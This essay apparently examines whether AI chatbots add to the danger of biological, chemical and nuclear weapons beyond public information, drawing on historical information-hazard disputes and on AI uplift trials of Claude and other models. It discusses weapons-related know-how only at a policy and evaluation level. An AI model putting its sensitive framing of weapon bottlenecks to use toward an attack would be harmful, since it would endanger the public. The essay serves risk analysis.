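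The experiment drew attention when the public learned of it in 2003 because, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, an official study from more than 30 years earlier had found essentially no secrets left in nuclear weapon design. But nobody built the device, and the Nuclear Museum considers it undetermined whether the physicists succeeded, because officials have blacked out so much of the report. The three physicists also ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and, unlike the designers of the first bomb, knew from the start that one was possible. In the terms of an uplift study, the experiment measured what experts could do with a library and included no novices.

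Three years may overstate the difficulty for experts. The physicists could have finished a simpler type of weapon much sooner, but they chose the harder one, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two reviewers said that a real government might care more about quick results.

Even with a finished design, the Nth country would still have faced nearly all of the expense. The physicists estimated in their report that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred, and they named plutonium as the major expense of the weapon. Nuclear explosives need fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined ready to use. Governments guard their stocks, and the plants that make the material are large and hard to hide.

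Al-Qaeda ran into this barrier. After the group fled Kabul in 2001, CNN found a 25-page document about nuclear weapons in one of its houses. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Al Qaeda Documents Outline Serious Weapons Program*, the document included a design that called for materials such as plutonium, which al-Qaeda probably didn't have. But Robert Selden, the third Livermore physicist, thought decades later that a terrorist group with great technical skill and a lot of resources could build a nuclear weapon.

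### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The US government sued to stop it and won. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes the ruling as one of the few in America to block publication of a story.

Morland said his information was already in the public domain. The government disputed this and argued that it could censor even public information if the pieces became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated." In March 1979 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin largely agreed in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* Judge Robert Warren said the article contained ideas he couldn't find in print elsewhere. He added that even the public parts had taken skill to assemble, since Morland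 had to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and ask the right questions.

Warren didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by steering it away from some approaches that don't work. He also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk." A wrong ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom in a way that a later court could repair, while a wrong ruling in its favor might contribute to a nuclear war.

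Much of the argument that AI models differ in kind from earlier sources of information already appears in Judge Warren's ruling on Morland's article. People now say that a chatbot combines scattered facts, picks out the relevant ones and saves its user from dead ends, and Warren said nearly the same of Morland. His ruling also shares a weakness with the early chatbot studies. He had many affidavits in which eminent people contradicted one another, but no estimate of how many months or years the article would save anyone.

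In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order because two government reports on hydrogen bombs had mistakenly been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. One of them contained all three of the concepts the government called the essential secret. Warren refused in his second ruling, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports, and he held that an accidental release did not put them in the public domain. The ruling may be legally sound, but it gave little protection against anyone who had already copied the reports.

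In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. Warren had counted five countries with hydrogen bombs. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested them, both after long and costly state programmes. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped either country.

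### Four disputes in biology

American law treats new information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they worked only from public sources. It has no such rule for biology. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, contrasts nuclear science, which governments guard closely, with the life sciences, where researchers try to share their results as widely as possible. Before 2001, people who worried about biological weapons mostly proposed tighter control of germs. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, some began to propose controls on what scientists publish.

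The first dispute was over a mousepox experiment published in 2001. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations had altered the virus and found that the new version killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that someone could make a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports several reactions. Australian officials thought publication safer, in part because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change without expecting the result. Some critics saw only danger in the paper. Others at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that the team shouldn't have done the experiment at all. Some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

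In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York published work showing that they had made infectious poliovirus from its publicly available genetic sequence and DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that specialists had little reason to be surprised, since other researchers had produced the virus from a DNA copy of its genome in 1981. The 2002 experiment changed the policy debate because the scientists had started without any live virus. In 2005 another team reconstructed the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic.

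The third dispute was over a mathematical model. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University estimated that several hundred thousand people would fall ill if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the American milk supply and the authorities were slow to notice. The Department of Health and Human Services called the paper a road map for terrorists and asked the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, not to publish it. The academy held it back for about a month, met with officials and then published it. In an accompanying editorial Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision partly by arguing that anyone could use a simple web search to find the information useful to a terrorist. This "already public" argument had the same gap as before, because Wein and Liu's contribution was to combine those facts into a scenario.

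The best-known dispute began in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals in the laboratory. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but seldom spread between people. Lewis and colleagues explain that opponents of publication feared someone would use the sequences to recreate the viruses, while supporters argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds.

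The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, at first wanted the journals to leave out the details that others would need to repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It now thought that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the benefit for disease surveillance was clearer. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

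Nobody is known to have used any of these papers in an attack. The board's reversal is weak evidence that its first advice was wrong, because new evidence on the danger was only part of what changed. Members also had to consider whether partly censoring a paper was workable, since many foreign health officials would have needed the missing parts. In the 12 to 6 vote, a third of them still thought the risk of Fouchier's paper was too high. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments on both sides largely unresolved.

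Withholding information can also do harm. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases to prevent misuse. This also kept most other scientists from working on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, they found that the toxin was less unusual than the first team had claimed, and they got different results when they tested the antitoxins. Publishing the sequence would probably have exposed the false alarm sooner.

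### Whether biology has an equivalent of plutonium

Decades of public nuclear physics have not given terrorists a bomb, and people sometimes cite this as a reason not to worry about public biology. The comparison works only if something in biology limits who can build a weapon, as fissile material does for nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues write that even someone with perfect knowledge would need something like a state's resources to build a nuclear weapon. A better explanation of the physics hardly helps someone who has no fissile material.

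Access to dangerous microbes is harder to restrict than access to plutonium. Many of them occur in nature, and they reproduce, so a thief or collector needs only a small sample. Smallpox comes closer to plutonium because the virus no longer circulates and officially only two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, keep it.

The poliovirus experiment weakened even this kind of barrier. *Principles of synthetic biology* concludes from it that access to natural pathogens is no longer necessary, though smallpox would be much harder to synthesize because its genome is far longer. Lewis and colleagues point out that information is particularly hazardous when it can replace a resource an attacker lacks. Written information cannot replace plutonium, but a genetic sequence can partly replace a sample of a virus.

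Screening orders for made-to-order DNA could substitute for the missing barrier, since the companies that sell it can check each order and refuse it. This control is weaker than the one on plutonium because DNA synthesis is an ordinary commercial service with thousands of legitimate users, and a government can't lock it away like a stock of fissile material. The price of synthesis had already fallen a great deal by 2014, and a buyer who looks around may need to find only one careless supplier.

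*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a "myth" that cheaper, outsourced DNA synthesis will make it easier for terrorists to create biological weapons. Someone who orders a DNA fragment still has to do difficult laboratory work with it. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biology suggest that money and written protocols don't guarantee success.

Making a biological weapon involves several obstacles, and the largest may be skill, which is partly a matter of knowledge. A chatbot can't supply plutonium, but it might help someone fix a failed experiment, if the people who expect models to be good at troubleshooting are right. The nuclear record is reassuring about open knowledge where a weapon also requires a scarce, guarded material, but much less so where the main obstacle is a lack of know-how.

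### Chemical plants and maps

Officials have also worried about information that is not scientific. By 2000 about 15,000 American chemical facilities had filed official estimates of how badly a worst-case leak would affect people nearby. The law required public access to the estimates, partly so that nearby residents could learn of the danger. Before the government decided whether to put them on the internet, it had to assess whether doing so would help terrorists.

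The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that posting scenarios for chemical plant leaks online would increase the risk of an attack. The data would offer "one-stop shopping" for anyone choosing a target, and people could read it anonymously. Supervised access would carry less risk, according to the assessment, but supervision was impossible on the internet. The government then kept the scenarios off the web and let people read them on paper in federal reading rooms. No terrorist is known to have caused a mass-casualty leak at an American chemical plant since, but that doesn't show whether the restriction worked, because it's possible that nobody would have used the data anyway.

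After September 11, federal agencies also took maps and other geographical data offline, and two of them asked RAND how much such data would help an attacker. For *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (2004), Baker, Lachman and colleagues searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or at most six datasets, looked both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

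The study by Baker and colleagues is one of the few to measure marginal risk rather than argue about it. They asked whether public data was useful to attackers, whether people could get the same information elsewhere (they checked more than 300 non-federal sources), and whether restricting it would do more good than harm. They noted that attackers mostly lack current, detailed knowledge of a site, such as its security routines, which they are more likely to get by watching the site than by reading a map. The researchers relied on their judgment of what an attacker would want, and they did not rule out that someone could exploit public data.

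The two assessments reached different conclusions partly because RAND checked whether each dataset had a substitute, while the Department of Justice worried about putting information on 15,000 facilities in one searchable place. If a terrorist could find the hazard at any single plant in a day, each record would fail RAND's test of uniqueness, but comparing all 15,000 by hand would take one person about 41 years. Testing facts one at a time misses the value of having them collected, and this also applies to checking whether each fact in a chatbot's answer appears on the web.

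### When warnings inform attackers

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Afghanistan, needed to replace a smashed laptop. He paid $1,100 for two computers that turned out to have been looted from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul, according to ArtsJournal (2004), citing his article in *The Atlantic*. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one.

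Files on an al-Qaeda computer included an outline of a project to develop chemical and biological weapons, and an April 1999 memo, apparently by al-Zawahiri. As quoted in Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, he wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings about how simple they were to make.

The memo is unusually good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to flatter or frighten Americans, but it is still one man's account of where an idea came from. The Combating Terrorism Center says al-Qaeda escalated its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, so the interest was probably older than the memo. Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo had made headlines around the world in 1995, and al-Zawahiri might have learned as much from that as from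 worried officials. Lewis and colleagues cite a similar case from before the Second World War, when Japan took the Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons as a sign that the weapons were useful and began its own programme.

According to al-Zawahiri, the general claim that the weapons were easy to make caught his attention. Leaving technical details out of a warning, as David Relman asked the *New York Times* to do with the chatbot answers he described, would not have prevented that. In the formula for added harm, such publicity increases the number of people who try but not each attempt's chance of success. A company or newspaper that exaggerates how much a chatbot can help a terrorist might therefore add to the danger even if the chatbot does not.

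People should still discuss such threats, because officials can't pay for vaccines, screening or better safeguards if nobody will talk about the danger. The claim that attracted al-Zawahiri was also misleading, and it may have drawn al-Qaeda into work the group was not very good at. But his case does count against vague and dramatic warnings, which tell defenders little and may be enough to interest an attacker.

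### Few attempts and no disaster

Since 1967, scientists have published many findings that caused alarm, and no reader is known to have used them to make a weapon that killed thousands. How reassuring this is depends on how many people tried. Suppose five groups had made a serious attempt, each with a 20% chance of success. All five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so five failures would be weak evidence that success is unlikely. A hundred failures would rule out a 20% chance and make even a 3% chance doubtful.

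The true number of attempts is probably nearer to five than to 100, but nobody has a reliable count. Al-Qaeda's programme shows how easily an attempt can go unnoticed. Outsiders might still believe the group had never tried if Afghanistan had not been invaded. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, lists what American forces found in the group's compounds after September 11: plans to produce mustard gas and nerve agents, laboratories for chemical and biological work, and videotapes of experiments. She writes that these finds disproved the idea that al-Qaeda's interest was theoretical or exaggerated. The WMD Commission, which reviewed American intelligence on such weapons, also described the evidence from Afghanistan as startling.

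That programme also seems to have been at an early stage. The Combating Terrorism Center mentions that the group ran crude chemical experiments and explored several biological agents. It also says that a former UN weapons inspector who reviewed the evidence in 2002 thought it virtually impossible that the group had a nuclear weapon. The war interrupted the work, so it is weak evidence of what al-Qaeda could have achieved with the open literature and ten more years.

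One biological attack from the period, the anthrax letters of 2001, did kill people. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army laboratory scientist who worked with anthrax. If so, he already had the material and the skill, and his case is weak evidence of what an outsider could do with published papers.

The small number of attempts is good news, but it has two possible explanations, with different implications for AI. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale, in which case a chatbot would have few people to help and attempts should stay rare. Or perhaps more people want to, but they choose guns and explosives because a biological weapon seems too hard to make. A tool that makes the work easier, or only makes it look easier, could then lead some of them to try. Al-Zawahiri's memo is some evidence for the second explanation, since he says al-Qaeda took notice of these weapons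 after hearing that they were simple to make.

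## Whether models beat web search at knowledge and planning

Al-Zawahiri's memo records what he believed about how hard these weapons are to make, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot makes the work easier. The easiest part to test is the desk work of answering technical questions and writing plans. The two best-known comparisons from 2024 found no clear advantage for chatbots over web search. Most later ones found a large advantage, although the plans still contained serious errors.

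### Two studies that found no clear advantage

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 experts, students and novices write plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Plans written with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even with a chatbot, novices produced plans with major flaws. The study's main weakness was that participants used public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect the safeguards.

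OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. The biologists given GPT-4 used a research version with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

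A gain of 0.88 points isn't obviously trivial, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. If 25 experts used each tool and individual scores typically varied by about two points (an invented figure), a true gain of 0.88 would miss statistical significance about two times in three. The two studies were good evidence against a huge advantage for the models of 2023, but they couldn't rule out a moderate one.

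A small trial by Kevin Esvelt in 2025 also found no gain. He asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a hypothetical kind of microbe that was new to them. Those who used a model did slightly worse than those who didn't, partly because some of its facts were invented, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has run the same planning trial on several of its models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, to avoid refusals. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

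According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the control group scored 25%, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those using Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had given a 1.53-fold gain. Anthropic also reported that plans written with the Claude 4 models contained substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's, though every participant who used Opus 4 still made at least one.

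Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at a 2.8-fold gain, equivalent to a score of 70%. Opus 4 scored just below that, but with a margin of 13 points either way, so the trial couldn't show whether it had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed these tests in June 2025, could not tell where the thresholds came from, and the grading rubric was unpublished. Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was a five-fold gain, which would have meant a score of 125%, an impossible result unless scores could exceed 100%. Epoch AI still thought the precaution was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible without proving it.

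Ratios like these also depend heavily on the control group's score. If that group had scored 35% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been only a 1.8-fold gain. In a small trial, a few unusually able people in the control group could raise its average that much.

The 2.53-fold figure is also old for this field. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for the much stronger Opus 4.6. It uses this expensive test only to decide whether weaker models need the stricter safeguards, and applies those safeguards to its strongest models without running the test.

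### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico* (computer-based) *Biology Tasks*, which Zhang, Knight and colleagues published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison. They used eight sets of biology tasks and two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written questions for two months, alternating between the web alone and the web plus models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did coding and longer tasks, each using only one of these two setups. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

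The web-only participants had to avoid Google's AI summaries, so they used something close to the plain web. The others could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models did better than web-only novices on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high with models, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, web-only novices were right about 5% of the time and novices with models over 17%, about three and a half times as often. Novices with models still got more than four answers in five wrong.

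Novices with models outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that both groups took. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31%. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. They worked fairly quickly, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Experts with the same models might have done even better.

The study's main weakness is that only ten people answered the written questions. Participants knew whether they had a model, and some already had experience testing or prompting language models. A few found questions from two public tests online. These problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on the pathogen test, where novices with only web search scored 10.4%, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

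Almost 90% of the participants with models reported no trouble with safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered participants. They may be right, but an exam question about laboratory work can easily pass for ordinary research, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to an openly malicious request.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, which AI companies often cite. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker has to pick all the true ones.

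The table combines the virologists' average reported by Epoch AI, the novices' average reported by Zhang and colleagues, and the scores Anthropic reports for its own models.

| Who took the test | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Novices with the web only | 5.1% |
| Virologists in their own specialities, with the web | 22.1% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025), without a human user | 39.7% |
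| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), without a human user | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), without a human user | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), without a human user | 58% |

The experts' score looks strangely low for people answering questions in their own field, probably in large part because one wrong choice loses the whole question. If a question has seven statements and someone judges each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, they'll get the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). Someone who is right about 92% of the statements will score about 56%. The virologists and the best models could therefore differ by roughly 12 points in how often they judge a single statement correctly, which would still be a real lead for the models, but a smaller one than the gap in the table.

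Small differences in score between models mean little. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Scores have also barely risen since April 2026, so the test may no longer distinguish the strongest models well.

Some evidence from outside the companies supports the claim that models are good at this kind of diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that models had surpassed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

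### A trial with trained biologists

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes the model and the company's tests of it. In one trial, biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task whose method was already public. Six people had only the internet, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

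The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, earning about 64% of the marks compared with 37%. Its protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

The control group had only six people, and an earlier round of the trial gives another reason for caution. In that round, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group using its successor. They had four days instead of three to spend their 16 hours, and the difference may also be due to chance. If an extra day or chance can change the average by a whole failure, the comparison between models isn't precise.

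Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and none seemed both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but doesn't mention an internet-only group for comparison. Without one, the trial can show how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them.

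### When the model does better alone

Novices with models often scored well below the best model working alone. On the molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for the best model. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the novices scored 42.2% and the best model scored 60.5%.

The novices could have copied the model's answers, but they didn't know which of several models would do best, and they couldn't reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Careful checking only helps someone who can recognise a mistake. If a model is right half the time and a novice replaces a random 30% of its answers with guesses that are right 5% of the time, the novice will score 36.5% on average.

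The behaviour that Zhang and colleagues recorded fits this explanation. About 83% of the novices with models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues credit the back-and-forth between person and model. But some participants had found questions from this test online, and the models working alone answered each question from a single prompt, which could also explain the gap.

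The gap suggests that novices could get more from the same models by trusting them more, but doing so would be risky outside a test. When novices with models felt completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, although web-only novices did worse, at about 35%. Testers of Mythos 5.1 also noticed that its errors more often went uncorrected when the user didn't know how to challenge them.

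The trained biologists didn't add much either. In five runs as an agent, Mythos Preview wrote the protocol without them and averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with the biologists' 4.3. With so few runs, the two figures are effectively equal.

It remains unclear whether beginners or experts gain more from AI models. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study, though not significantly. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in subjects the user knew least about, but one warned that it might only seem that way because people miss errors outside their own field. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that users with more expertise got more out of the model in chemistry.

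### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" level is similar to CB-1. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

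Anthropic treats its strongest models as if they had reached the threshold for known weapons. It has done so for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company says it is hard to be confident that any of the Mythos models has reached the threshold, but it applies the safeguards without waiting for proof. Its decision is therefore not a finding that a student with Claude could build a weapon.

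Anthropic has judged that none of the three Mythos models reaches the threshold for novel weapons. It was fairly comfortable with that conclusion in April, but in June it called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances.

Anthropic had changed the CB-2 threshold between April and June. In April, it meant the ability to "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic warned then that this wording, read literally, already applied to many models, and said it would probably revise it. By June, a model had to be able to replace scarce experts. Mythos 5 might well have met the April definition. The new definition is defensible, since almost any useful tool helps an expert team somewhat,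 but "not CB-2" was less reassuring in June than it would have been in April.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was near the threshold came from an exercise in crop protection. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure the gap between generalists and specialists without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

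The June card also compares the model with the internet in a small chemistry trial. Seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet, all working separately on a novel chemical threat. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant uplift. The plans looked plausible but depended on untested assumptions and on production steps that the model couldn't solve. Three people are also too few to show what chemists can usually do with the web alone.

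Little had changed by September. Anthropic found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 but considered it weak at producing new ideas, poor at strategic judgment and prone to errors that only an expert would catch. Biologists who tested it gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it 0, the score for a model no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search.

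These are largely Anthropic's judgments of its own products. Outside firms and experts take part, but Anthropic designs much of the testing and draws the conclusion. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold for novel weapons. But it criticized Anthropic for relying on the opinions of very few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and for disclosing no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, though Anthropic had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks.

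Epoch AI pointed out that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result obliges them to add safeguards. Critics who accuse the companies of hype suspect instead that they exaggerate the risks. Anthropic publishes enough about its tests for others to criticize them, but in June 2025 Epoch AI could find no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had tested their models for biological risk.

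### From a better plan to a weapon

The biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote better plans but had not produced a working method. Cutting the number of critical errors in a protocol from seven to four doesn't make it work, because any one of the remaining errors would ruin the result.

Because errors compound, a further drop in their number could still matter a great deal. If the 18 possible failures in Anthropic's trial were equally likely and independent, the chance of a flawless protocol would be 0.03% at an average of 6.6 failures, 0.7% at 4.3, and 15% at 1.8, the level Anthropic considered notable. These percentages are only rough because real errors aren't independent. A grader marking a finished document also can't allow for errors that an attacker would correct along the way.

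An attacker with a flawless document would still have to get equipment and materials, do the laboratory work, and avoid attracting attention. Anthropic emphasises that the procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol, and trials in real laboratories have tested whether novices can do such work. In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic gives three reasons why it can't translate its scores into a level of danger: it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and it has to test models on harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

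According to Epoch AI, a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work. As models improved, the tests therefore gave people much less reassurance, but they did not become good evidence of danger.

### What remains of the "already public" argument

The uplift studies test the claim that a chatbot adds little to public information, because their control groups could use the public web. In the February 2026 study, novices with only the web did far worse on most tests than novices with a chatbot, even though they had hours to search on some tasks. If being public made information easy to use, the two groups should have done about equally well.

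In 2023, 1a3orn asked for evidence that models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. That evidence now exists for novices answering difficult biology questions. But no study of written answers can settle 1a3orn's other question, whether a lack of information is what stops people from making a weapon.

Models failed to help on only one set of tasks, a long virology problem for which the researchers gave novices the published paper describing the relevant method. Web-only novices scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices given the paper only had to read the right source instead of searching for it. The result is shaky, since the instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to answer. If it holds up, much of a model's advantage on such tasks comes from finding the right source,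 which a good librarian could also do.

Models can't be helping only by finding sources. They raised novices' scores more than five-fold on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose answers were not supposed to be online. The novices most often said the most useful help was explaining things and finding information, but Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the written responses suggested that correcting major errors accounted for more of the improvement. That estimate is very uncertain, but it fits the view that models help by diagnosing mistakes as well as by finding sources.

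## Whether practical skill still stops people who have the information

A novice who gets a correct diagnosis from a model still has to carry out the repair, and many people who doubt that chatbots add much danger rely on this point. The argument is older than chatbots. Two sociologists developed an influential version of it about nuclear weapons.

### Knowledge that stays in people

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the paper's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send to a stranger, and tacit knowledge, which documents alone can't pass on. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be partly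 "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent some of the work instead of copying it.

They also made their argument in The Independent. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment later designed a bomb from the open literature, although nobody had to make their design work. Their result suggests that the design itself depended less on experience than this history implies.

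Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, that practical skill remains a barrier to making biological weapons, drawing on archives and her interviews with former weapons scientists. According to the publisher's description, living organisms behave unpredictably, which makes specialised knowledge more important. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, wrote that audiences at his talks almost always asked why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if it was so easy. He had never had an answer that satisfied him, and he found her explanation convincing.

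The best example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers, at an institute in Russia, sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff couldn't produce the weapon until a team from Russia came to work alongside them, and adapting the method to the new site took three more years of testing. The weapon they made differed from the original.

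The plant had trained staff, a superpower's money and the designers' own instructions, so the case is good evidence that documents can be insufficient. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, because the plant had to meet an army's needs, and someone content with a cruder weapon might avoid some of its problems. People who expect models to be good tutors could also point out that the staff made progress once they had someone to ask. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that the visitors did more than answer questions, because she thinks people who work side by side pass on habits that none of them notice.

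### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, is the usual test case because few terrorists have had better resources. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological programme the most extensive by any non-state group to date. In the early 1990s the cult tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons, but nobody is known to have died from either.

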